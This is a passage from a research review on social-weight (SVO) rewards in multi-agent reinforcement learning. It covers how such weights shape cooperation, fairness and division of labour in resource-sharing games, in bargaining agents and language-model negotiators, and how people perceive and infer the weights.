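The formula helps explain why a taker has little reason to stop. The angle depends only on proportions, so if everyone else in the group picks no apples, it is 0° whether the taker picks one apple or a hundred. The taker's penalty therefore stays the same while each extra apple adds 1 to its reward. Agents in such populations also kept to their roles when the make-up of their group changed.

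Takers and servers have the same angle and reward function but behave in opposite ways, which makes it hard to infer an agent's social weight from its actions. An observer who watched only a taker would probably call it selfish.

Mixed populations could divide the roles by target, since agents with lower targets had more reason to pick apples. An agent at 60° meets its target when the others earn 1.7 times as much as it does, so it still needs some reward of its own. In Cleanup, the mixed 75° populations earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, with an equality of 0.87. In HarvestPatch, they earned less than the altruists but shared the rewards much more equally.

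McKee and colleagues attribute the benefit to the diversity of the agents, but they did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the benefit could come partly from an average angle below 90°. The only average angle at which they trained both kinds of population was 45°, where mixing made little difference in either game. Their comparison of median returns (27.8 for mixed and 15.8 for uniform populations in HarvestPatch) doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either, because it pools populations with different average angles.

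### Where turning the dial has an effect

In Cleanup, a population at 45° earned almost nothing, and so did mixed populations with averages of 15°, 30° and 45°. At an average of 60°, the standard deviation between populations was larger than the mean, which suggests that some solved the problem and others did not. An operator could therefore change the angle through half its range with almost no change in the harvest.

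One likely reason is that a little cleaning has no effect while the river is too dirty for apples to grow. The target form may be another, because it rewards an agent at 45° for equal shares, and shares are already equal when nobody earns anything.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same reward in nine grid-world games, with all the agents in a game set to the same angle. The table gives the returns for six of the games.

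| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 11.81 | 60.38 | 160.43 | 162.25 | 162.46 |
| Mushrooms | 5.94 | 51.26 | 291.55 | 321.22 | 400.85 |
| Coop Mining | 210.26 | 207.96 | 415.99 | 630.32 | 647.61 |
| Harvest: Open | 79.71 | 68.96 | 68.28 | 238.40 | 254.54 |
| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.58 | 1,060.25 | 1,410.53 |
| Gift Refinement | 104.29 | 105.09 | 105.22 | 107.38 | 227.95 |

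Clean Up again shows almost no effect in the lower half of the range. In Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2, nearly all the improvement comes before 45°. In Gift Refinement, where tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away, the improvement comes only after 67.5°. A setting that works in one game may therefore do nothing in another. Game theory predicts abrupt changes like these near a threshold, and they also occur with the linear mix. In one seven-player game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the group's average total rose from 295 to 540 as c rose from 0.67 to 0.71.

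Guo and colleagues tuned w with agents at 90° before they varied the angle, much as McKee and colleagues had done. This favours agents at 90°, and agents at smaller angles might have done better with a different w.

Doing the helpful act more often did not always lead to a better result. In Harvest: Open, Guo and colleagues counted the apples left on the map. Selfish agents left about 1, agents that all received the group's total reward left 24, and altruists at 90° left 38. But the altruists earned about 255, while the agents with the shared reward earned about 420. The altruists left apples for others who were also leaving them, just as overly considerate players in Chicken both give up their turn.

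Linear sharing in Clean Up also worked best below the maximum setting. The group earned nothing without sharing, 1,780 when each agent counted each other agent's reward half as much as its own, and 970 when it counted all rewards equally. For seven agents, the last two settings correspond to c = 0.75 and c = 0.86. Guo and colleagues suggest that some self-interest makes learning easier, because when an agent is rewarded only with the group total, it is hard to determine which of its actions helped.

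### Coloured tokens and harmful mushrooms

The games so far mostly compare selfish behaviour with different degrees of help. Madhushani and colleagues also trained a mildly spiteful agent, set to −15°, and covered more kinds of conflict.

In three of the games, two agents walk around a map and collect green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs from Stag Hunt, Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the game. Each agent plays a mix of the two strategies, weighted by the share of each colour among its tokens. Agents start with one token of each colour, so an agent that has picked up four more green ones plays "cooperate" with a weight of five sixths.

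Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, repeated the training three times and averaged the tokens over 500 interactions. In all three games, the agents held clearly different mixes, with more green tokens at higher angles. They describe the ratio of red to green as rising with the angle, which must be a slip, since red stands for defection. They also trained four agents without a social weight, which ended up with similar mixes, so chance in training is unlikely to have caused the differences between the other agents.

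Unlike a collision rate, the tokens show an intention before it has any effect. But the experiment included no settings between 0° and 60°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, theory places the change to mutual cooperation at about 34°, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents changed suddenly or gradually.

The fourth game has five players and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives every player 0.4, and a blue one gives 0.75 to each player except the eater. An orange one takes 0.1 from the eater and destroys each red mushroom on the map with 25 per cent probability. The cosine and sine formula gives the following immediate rewards for eating each kind.

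| Angle | Red | Green | Blue | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 0.97 | 0.28 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

If only immediate reward counts, red mushrooms are best for agents with angles up to about 53°, and blue ones are best above that. The choice is complicated by two other effects of eating a green or blue mushroom: it freezes the agent for 10 or 15 steps, but it also makes more mushrooms grow. The agents still behaved much as you would expect from the table. Those with high angles tended to eat more green and blue mushrooms, while those with low or negative angles ate red and even orange ones.

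Eating an orange mushroom is the clearest harmful act in these experiments, but −15° hardly seems enough to motivate it. If all five players would have eaten equal shares of the destroyed mushrooms, the eater loses as much as the others do on average, and at −15° its own loss counts nearly four times as much as their average loss. Spite would increase the eater's weighted reward only if the others would have eaten most of the destroyed mushrooms. The agents may have learned to eat orange mushrooms when this was the case, or they may have eaten some by mistake.

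Language models can also act out an SVO angle without being trained on it. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), each language-model player in the resource-sharing game Port of Mars received a description of the SVO measure and an angle to represent. Players with the highest angles used noticeably fewer "dirty" cards, and self-interested players far more often asked for more resources than they offered. The angle works as an instruction here, so the result gives little evidence about how a reward shapes behaviour.

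### Altruism sets how much work gets done, fairness who does it

The split into takers and servers suggests that a designer may need a separate control for fairness. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a manuscript that they released in July 2026, add one to the linear mix:

reward = ((1 − c) × own^ρ + c × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

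At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary linear mix, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal results more. With c = 0.5, a split of 10 and 0 is worth more than a split of 4 and 4 under the linear mix, but at ρ = 0.2 the first is worth 0.31 and the second 4. Like Xu and colleagues, Wei and colleagues apply their formula to future totals rather than to each step's reward.

They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup with c = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, and made the task harder by making half of all cleaning attempts fail. They called an agent a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. Both agents were cleaners in 9 of 10 training runs. When the agents instead learned from their average reward, one cleaned and the other relied on its cleaning in all 10 runs. The fairer pairs also harvested more, about 310 apples per episode compared with 180. When cleaning attempts did not fail this way, both agents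 became cleaners in only 6 of 10 runs, so the difficulty of the task also encouraged them to share the work.

When the two controls were varied separately, raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 made the agents clean more and share the cleaning more evenly, but at extremely high altruism both rewards and work became much less evenly shared. Lowering ρ hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but made the agents divide it more equally. A single social weight therefore does not fully determine how agents divide the work, even when they are clearly willing to help.

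Fairness made little difference in Harvest because agents tended to earn similar amounts anyway. Altruism did more to keep them from using up the map's resources.

### When equal shares become a reason to harm

A preference for equal shares can cause problems when agents differ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness over Equality*, using a version of Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. The agents aimed for equal rewards under the target form and could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps.

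If all ten agents pick the same number of apples, a low-reward agent observes an angle of about 65° and a high-reward agent about 32°. Both miss the 45° target, which was meant to produce fairness, even though they behave identically. The target gives low-reward agents a motive for aggression, because they can get closer to it by preventing high-reward agents from earning. They appear to have done this. Both groups fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues concluded that the low-reward agents were targeting them.

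They solve this by rescaling each agent's recent reward so that its lowest value so far is 0 and its highest is 1, then using the rescaled rewards to calculate the angle. They also let agents estimate how well others are doing from those they can see, and allow a stronger social motive for agents with more power over the game. With these changes, the high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game than the low-reward ones, and the group harvested more sustainably. Some agents still earn three times as much per apple, and accepting that difference is a choice about what counts as fair.

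Demir and colleagues also point out that the target angle is ambiguous when rewards can be negative. An agent observes −45° both when it gains 5 while the others lose 5, which would be very selfish, and when it loses 5 while the others gain 5, which would be very generous.

### Caring about rewards that an agent cannot see

Nearly all these methods give each agent the exact rewards of the others, information that people and competing companies' machines would not normally have. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replaced these rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. During training, it applies this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place.

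The researchers compared several social preferences in Clean Up with five agents. Benevolence adds the other agents' average outcome to an agent's reward, and inequity aversion penalises an agent for being behind or ahead of the others. The table gives averages over eight training runs they had not used for tuning.

| Preference | Source of others' rewards | Group total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
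| None | – | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, added to the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, used in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates, with a look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolent agents with true rewards showed the same pattern as the 2020 altruists, despite the different formula. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Using estimates alone did not change this (third row). The division became somewhat fairer when the estimates affected how strongly training reinforced each action, rather than the reward itself.

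The inequity-averse agents in the last row each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and their total was about 12 per cent below the highest. Their look-ahead adds the future reward that an agent expects from another's position. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. With true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating. Much of the difference between the last two rows therefore comes from the look-ahead, and it does not show that hiding rewards makes agents fairer.

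The same preference did badly in Commons Harvest, where inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged a total of −1,935. The total could be negative only because they fired beams at one another. Benevolent agents with true rewards earned 657 in total, three times as much as selfish ones, but their poorest agent earned less than 1, compared with 28 among the selfish agents. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead stopped cooperating because they reacted to gaps in reward that did not exist.

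The burden is even plainer in a third game, Escape Room. At least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. Several methods reached the maximum total of 17, but the same agents then pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues added a record of past earnings that reduced the value of further gains for agents already ahead. This spread the losses among the agents, who had a reason to take turns but could not tell whose turn it was, and the group reached only about a quarter of the maximum.

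Finally, the researchers gave two of the five agents in Clean Up a reward of 2 for each apple, which made the agents' estimates of one another's rewards wrong. The agents still cooperated, but these two ate about as many apples as the others and so received about twice the reward. Agents with access to the true rewards did not correct for this difference either.

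## Bargaining experiments, between agents and with people

In a bargaining game, either player can leave both with nothing by refusing to agree. Usually neither knows what the other wants, so a generous agent can still reach a poor outcome for both sides by giving up things its partner hardly values.

### Why an even split can waste value

Most of the experiments use the same kind of task. Two players see a pool of items, and each has private values for them. They take turns proposing how to divide the items. If they agree, each scores the value of the items it receives, and if they don't, both score zero.

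Suppose the pool holds two books and two balls. Player A values a book at 4 and a ball at 1, while B values a book at 1 and a ball at 4, so the whole pool is worth 10 to each. If each takes one book and one ball, both score 5. If A takes both books and B takes both balls, both score 8. The even split looks fair, but its combined score is 10 points, 6 fewer than the 16 available.

A linear social weight c favours the better division over a wide range of c. If A gives up a ball, it loses 1 point and B gains 4, so A's effective payoff rises once c exceeds 0.2. If A gives up a book, it loses 4 points and B gains only 1, so this raises A's effective payoff only when c exceeds 0.8. For c between 0.2 and 0.8, each agent would choose the 8–8 division even if it could dictate the outcome, but the two still need to find out that they value the items differently.

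### Selfish rewards, summed rewards and talk

In 2018, Cao and colleagues trained agents to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each unit worth 0 to 10 points. The researchers drew the turn limit at random, between 4 and 10. When the limit was always ten, the agent with the last offer could wait and then demand nearly everything, as in the one-offer game.

The agents could communicate through binding proposals, which took effect if the partner accepted them, and through strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start of training. Economists call messages like these strings cheap talk, because they don't commit the sender to anything and the receiver can't check them. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent could still accept its partner's latest proposal but couldn't see it.

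Selfish agents that saw each other's proposals learned to bargain. They opened with high demands and then made concessions, and each ended up with more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. In one exchange, the last proposal gave the two agents 37 and 35 points, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

The agents made no use of the symbols. They mostly repeated a single one and claimed the whole pool on every turn, so sometimes one agent got everything and sometimes the other did. The table shows the range of the middle half of the results, as a percentage of the highest possible joint score.

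| What the agents could exchange | Selfish pairs | Pairs rewarded for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 81–95 | 89–100 |
| Symbols | 61–94 | 100 |
| Both | 81–95 | 88–100 |
| Neither | 62–97 | 93–100 |

Agents rewarded for the sum of both scores (c = 0.5) did best with symbols alone, averaging 99 per cent. In one game, the first agent claimed the only strawberry, worth 9 points to it and 10 to its partner, but dropped the claim after the partner's message. A selfish agent would have had no reason to give up 9 points so that its partner could gain 10.

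Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. It guessed 81 per cent of the second agent's values correctly and 26 per cent of the first agent's, against 20 per cent by chance. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first to work out the division.

Changing the reward mattered more than letting the agents talk, however. Without communication, pairs rewarded for the sum averaged 95 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for selfish pairs. If only the total counts, letting one agent take everything it values at all is often a fairly good solution, but it can be very unequal. To maximise the total, an agent that values every item at 9 should get the whole pool when its partner values every item at 8.

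The experiment used only two settings of the weight, so it cannot show how considerate agents must be before they have a reason to send informative messages. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge, so messages might start to become informative somewhere between c = 0 and c = 0.5.

The summed reward also left agents open to exploitation. When Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent among ten partners it could tell apart, the agent obtained at least 95 per cent of the pool's value from the prosocial ones. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used a simplified version of the game, in which agents with shared rewards did well with each other but badly against selfish agents.

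### Paid only for optimal deals

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) had agents negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth positive or negative points to each agent. An agent's positive clauses added up to 12 and its negative ones to −12. An offer listed the clauses to include, and the agents reached a deal when one repeated the other's offer. They had 30 offers to reach a deal.

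A selfish agent's reward was its own points. An agent called prosocial also received its own points, but only if the deal was optimal, meaning that both sides gained and neither could gain more without the other getting less. Any other deal brought it a penalty of 0.5. No value of c describes this motive. Given two optimal deals, one worth 9 to the agent and 1 to its partner and the other worth 5 to each, the prosocial agent prefers the first.

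The agents' design also limited how cooperative they could be. The neural network set only how many clauses of the partner's last offer to change, and a fixed rule then picked the changes that benefited the agent most. An agent could learn to ask for less, but it couldn't choose concessions based on how much they would help the partner.

Sunder and colleagues trained agents in pairs, with two prosocial agents, two selfish agents, or one of each. This produced four kinds of agent, because a selfish agent trained with a prosocial one behaved differently from one trained with another selfish agent. They then tested the agents with both their training partners and unfamiliar ones. Scores in the table are fractions of the 12-point maximum, and the best possible joint score averaged 1.40.

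| Pair | Deals reached (%) | Optimal deals (%) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents, trained together | 96 | 82 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Two selfish agents, trained together | 88 | 75 | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| Selfish and prosocial, trained together | 92 | 87 | 0.73 and 0.55 |
| Two selfish agents with different training partners | 59 | 56 | 0.42 and 0.48 |
| Two prosocial agents with different training partners | 98 | 63 | 0.51 and 0.68 |

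Two prosocial agents had the highest joint score, but the mixed pair reached optimal deals more often. Sunder and colleagues explain that two accommodating agents sometimes accept a clause that is bad for both. In their example, the contract ended up with a clause worth −1 to each side, which a selfish partner would have struck out.

In the last row, both agents had the same reward, but the one trained against a selfish partner scored 0.17 more than the one trained against a prosocial partner. That gap is almost as large as the 0.18 gap between the selfish and prosocial agents that had trained together. So an agent's training partner affected how tough it became about as much as its reward did. The selfish agents also seem to have learned to bargain with one particular opponent, since they reached far fewer deals with selfish agents from other pairings.

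### Finer changes in the weight

Neither of these 2018 studies shows what happens between its few settings. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, tested a negotiating program, HerbT+, at eleven settings in three-party bargaining. The program maximises

β × average of all three scores + (1 − β) × own score

and the researchers raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Because the average includes the program's own score, β = 1 means that it counts everyone equally. If c is the weight on the average of the two others, it equals two thirds of β, so the test covered values of c from 0 to 0.67.

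HerbT+ follows a hand-written strategy. It estimates how likely each opponent is to accept a given deal and treats this probability as a sign of how much the opponent would gain. Stern and colleagues ran it against 63 programs from an annual negotiation competition and compared it with 15 of the best. At β = 1, it produced the highest average score for all parties in six of seven scenarios. The exception was the only scenario where deals did not lose value over time. HerbT+ tends to settle early, which helps everyone when delay makes a deal worth less. In one scenario, it led the other programs when deals lost value over time but fell behind several of them when the researchers removed that loss.

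The results are only final scores, so they don't show how HerbT+ changed its offers as β rose. The competing programs kept their own strategies throughout, and only the formula for scoring them changed with β. The study shows that one design can serve many goals, but it offers little evidence of how visible the setting would be to the other parties.

A test with fewer settings gives a clearer picture of the offers. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, used conversations in which two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points, depending on the camper's priorities, so the whole pool is worth 36. A language model estimates the partner's priorities from the conversation, and a planner then picks the division with the highest value of

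own points + λ × partner's expected points

At λ = 0.2 the planner kept all 36 points, and at 0.6 it kept 34.4 on average. At λ = 1 it kept between 13.5 and 21.2 points, depending on how compatible the campers' priorities were. This was close to the share of the people in the same conversations, who ended up with about 18. At λ = 2 the planner gave everything away.

The values of the packages explain these results. Giving one away raises the planner's total only if λ times its value to the partner exceeds its value to the planner. The most favourable case is a package worth 3 to the planner and 5 to the partner, so below λ = 0.6 the planner never gives anything up. Above λ = 1.67 it gives up even a package worth 5 to it and 3 to the partner. The planner's behaviour changes only between these limits, which correspond to c = 0.375 and c = 0.625. The change is spread over a quarter of c's range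 because the campers value the packages differently. In the one-offer game, it all happens at c = 0.5.

Cui and Lin call the weight an exchange rate and warn that a label such as "prosocial" means little until the weight is matched to the size of the stakes. In one test, they gave selfish negotiators a weight of 0.2 and prosocial negotiators 0.6, and both kinds kept nearly everything. In another test, they used weights of 1 and 2.

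The planner's formula also leaves out whether the partner would agree. A person would be very unlikely to accept a division in which the other side keeps all 36 points. Reinforcement learning agents can discover this, but only if their training partners sometimes refuse.

### Failed negotiations with people

Sunder et al. also had 38 of their colleagues negotiate with the contract agents. The people had an incentive to outscore the agent, which probably made them more competitive. The agents' average scores were similar whatever their training, from 0.57 to 0.61, but their human partners averaged about 0.6 with the two prosocial agents and about 0.4 with the two selfish ones. More than a quarter of the negotiations with selfish agents failed, compared with 7 to 13 per cent of those with prosocial ones.

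Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced failures of this kind to the training partner. They used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players chat in English about how to divide books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each player. The usual method first trains a model to imitate human conversations and then trains an agent against a fixed copy of that model. About 80 per cent of the human conversations end in a deal, so the imitation learns to agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a deal that gave it 0 points and the agent 8. An agent that practises with such a partner can't learn that people sometimes walk away.

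Chawla and colleagues varied the reward and the training partner separately. A selfish agent's reward was its own points. A "fair" agent's reward was its own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two scores, a form of inequity aversion. Both players got zero if they had not agreed after 20 messages. To a fair agent, an 8–8 deal is worth 8 and a 10–4 deal is worth 5.5, but a deal that gives it 3 and its partner 8 is worth −0.75, which is worse than no deal. Each agent trained with one of three partners: the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent.

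Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with about 100 people, who each played once. The scores in the table count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2 |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8 |
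| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7 |

The agents did not differ significantly in the points they earned for themselves. Selfish agents scored higher than fair ones only when Chawla and colleagues excluded failed negotiations (6.79 points compared with 6.28). The selfish agents bargained harder but lost this advantage when people walked away.

The selfish agent that had trained with a selfish partner, however, produced the highest scores for people and the highest joint score, while its own score was close to those of the fair agents. Chawla and colleagues think it learned to give in because its training partner did not. It also found better trades. In one conversation, it let a person have the only book, worth 10 to that person, and took the ball and two hats, worth 7 to itself.

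This agent's reward gave no weight to the other side, yet people did at least as well with it as with agents rewarded for fairness. People scored only about 0.3 points more with it than with the best fair agent, a difference that chance could explain. The differences among the selfish agents are more reliable. They all had the same reward, but their share of failed negotiations ranged from about 10 to 24 per cent depending on the training partner. The partner made almost no difference for the fair agents.

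People were also clearly more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better, although the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner came close. None of these people had to deal with the same agent again. In a longer relationship, how people felt about a deal might matter as much as the points.

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, had 129 people play Deal or No Deal with five agents for real money. The researchers had trained more than 100 agents and chose four based on results in games among those agents: the two that earned most, the one with the highest joint score and the one with the smallest inequality. The fifth was an ordinary agent trained by self-play. The labels "competitive" and "fair" therefore describe the agents' results, and no single number in the reward distinguishes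 one kind from the other.

| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People paired with each other averaged 6.93 points each. Only the fair agent came close to this when paired with people. The two agents that had earned the most points with other agents earned the least with people, though the differences between the agents' own scores are small compared with their margins of error.

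Li and colleagues chose the fair agent because it produced the most equal scores with other agents, but with people it had the largest average score gap, 1.4 points in the person's favour. The cooperative agent also did worse with people than with agents on a measure that combines both sides' gains. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on conventions that only agents shared.

### Two ideas of a fair deal

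Two cooperative agents can still fail to agree. Suppose the agents of two companies must agree on one of two contracts. The first is worth 9 to one company and 3 to the other, and the second is worth 5 to each. An agent that aims for the largest total prefers the first, and an agent that aims to help whichever company is worse off prefers the second. If each insists on its choice, both companies get nothing.

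Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, say that normative disagreement arises when several deals would each benefit both sides but different impartial principles favour different deals. An impartial principle gives the same answer if the players swap places. Normative disagreement does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone can see what it means to cooperate. Some deals are not favoured by any impartial principle, such as one that gives the players payoffs of 1 and 11 when they could have 15 and 10.

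The researchers trained agents separately and then had them play together, as might happen if two companies each bought or built their own negotiator. Many of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a given principle and punishing a partner that departed from it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In two games with several reasonable deals, separately trained agents that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse. In one of these games, an agent sometimes punished its partner for following a different idea of fairness, as if the partner had cheated.

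Their remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable principles. If the partner seems to follow a different principle, the agent switches to another on its list, and it punishes only real cheating. Negotiations then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either the largest total or more equal shares will always end up with the more equal shares if its partner accepts nothing else. A company may therefore prefer to send a stubborn agent, and if both sides do so, negotiations can fail as they did before.

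Giving both agents the same social weight would not necessarily make them agree. An SVO of 45° can mean maximizing the total in one formula and equalizing shares in another, so two agents with that setting could still disagree over the two contracts. Two agents at c = 0.5 in the linear form would both aim for the largest total, but to agree on a contract they would also have to measure the two companies' gains in the same units. Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, but real negotiators often have reason to hide or exaggerate theirs.

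### Language models that bargain

The agents in these experiments with people were small compared with the large language models that researchers train to bargain in 2026. Several recent studies reward the model for its own result. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a model playing Deal or No Deal receives a reward of 1 for items worth half the maximum, 2 for getting everything and 0 for no deal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) rewards a seller for how much the deal is worth to it and deducts a fixed penalty if there is no deal.

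This training can be very effective. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters obtained more than twice the share of the available gain that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4. Before training, the models in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tended to give in quickly when they met resistance. Afterwards they conceded more selectively, and in bargaining over a price they used phrases such as "final offer" or "firm limit" in 13.3 per cent of their messages. The share of negotiations that failed fell from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent during reinforcement learning. People might walk away from such firmness more often, as they did from the selfish agents of Chawla and colleagues.

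The seller in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* trains against a buyer that never changes and has no reward of its own. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also uses a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, partly because two models that adapt to each other can settle into useless habits. A fixed opponent makes training more stable, but the model learns how tough to be from that one opponent's patience.

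Studies that reward a model only for its own result cannot show how c would affect its offers. Cui and Lin's formula includes the partner's gain, but only in the planner, not in training. Other researchers have trained language models on summed rewards in social dilemmas, where players decide whether to cooperate rather than what price to accept. A shared goal can also be something other than a sum of points. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains a model on discussions between personas with different views about how to answer a request, such as one for a plan to organise a home office. Discussions that end without agreement earn nothing, and the rate of agreement rose from about 92 to 97 per cent during training.

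Lowering the reward for a failed negotiation can make an agent act as if it had a higher social weight. Suppose a seller and a buyer can share a gain of 10. The seller can demand 8, which the buyer accepts 70 per cent of the time, or 5, which the buyer accepts 95 per cent of the time. A selfish seller expects 5.6 from the first demand and 4.75 from the second, so it demands 8. It would switch to 5 if its social weight rose above about 0.2, or if the weight stayed at zero and each failure carried a penalty of more than 3.4 points.

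A buyer could not tell from the price alone which of the two changes the developer had made, but the changes lead to different behaviour when a deal is bad. If both sides would lose 2 points from a deal, a seller with c = 0.2 and no penalty would refuse it, while a selfish seller with a penalty of 3.5 would accept it to avoid the larger loss. The reward in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* has a milder form of this problem. Its outcome score is zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss, so the score gives the model no direct reason to prefer walking away.

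## Whether observers can infer the weight from behaviour

In example paths from the narrow-street experiment, cars yielded earlier at a higher c. A social weight can be interpretable in that sense, but another driver, a passenger or a regulator may need more than that. The table lists four tests that the relation between weight and behaviour might have to pass.

| Test | Question | Kind of study that bears on it |
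|---|---|---|
| Direction | Do actions change in one direction as the weight rises? | Counts of a helpful or harmful action at many settings |
| Prediction | Can an observer who knows the weight say in advance how the actions will change? | Forecasts for settings or encounters the observer has not seen |
| Recovery | Can an observer who sees only the actions work out the weight? | Estimates, by people or programs, of a weight the researchers know |
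| Transfer | Does the relation hold with other partners, roads or tasks? | The same settings in a situation that played no part in training or fitting |

Most of the evidence on direction comes from counting single actions in the resource-sharing games, such as the cleaning that Wei and colleagues measured between c = 0.1 and c = 0.9. The studies below are mainly about recovery, but some are also relevant to prediction and transfer.

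Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with thresholds at 0.2 and 0.4, two players at c = 0.1 always defect, so an observer who knows c can predict their choices perfectly. But an observer who sees both defect every time learns only that c is below 0.2. Transfer can fail even where recovery works. A higher social weight made cars slower on the narrow street but faster in the merging task that Poots studied. An observer could learn to infer a car's social weight from its speed in either setting, but would then rank the cars' weights in reverse order in the other.

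### How people judged selfish and prosocial agents

People quickly form impressions of strangers, which psychologists describe along two dimensions. Warmth is how well the stranger's goals seem to fit with one's own, and competence is how well the stranger can achieve them. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether people's impressions of an agent depend on its SVO.

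The researchers used Coins, a game in which any coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. They trained agents with an SVO of 0° or 45°. The selfish agents, at 0°, picked up every coin they could, while the agents at 45° collected fewer coins but learned to leave the other player's alone. To vary competence, the researchers made a second version of each agent in which the program replaced half of the agent's chosen moves.

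Across three online studies, 501 people played one-minute rounds and then rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" the agent was. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that people tended to prefer agents they rated higher on that dimension.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Agents each person met | All four | All four | One |
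| Payoffs | Gains and losses | Gains only | Gains only |
| Measure of preference | Stated comparison of two agents | Stated comparison of two agents | Choice to play again with the agent or alone |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No significant effect |

People rated the agents at 45° as much warmer in all three studies. The test statistics imply that SVO accounted for roughly 48 per cent of the variation in warmth ratings in Study 1, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis, and about 26 per cent in Study 3, where each person had seen the agent for only a minute. The replaced moves accounted for less of the variation in competence ratings, about 6 and 11 per cent in the same two studies, which suggests that people in this game noticed an agent's motive more readily than its clumsiness.

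Perceived warmth and competence together predicted people's preferences better than their scores with an agent did. In Study 3, these perceptions were also a better predictor of whether a person chose to play again than which of the four agents that person had met. People's impressions therefore depended partly on things that the agent's two settings do not determine, such as how a particular round went.

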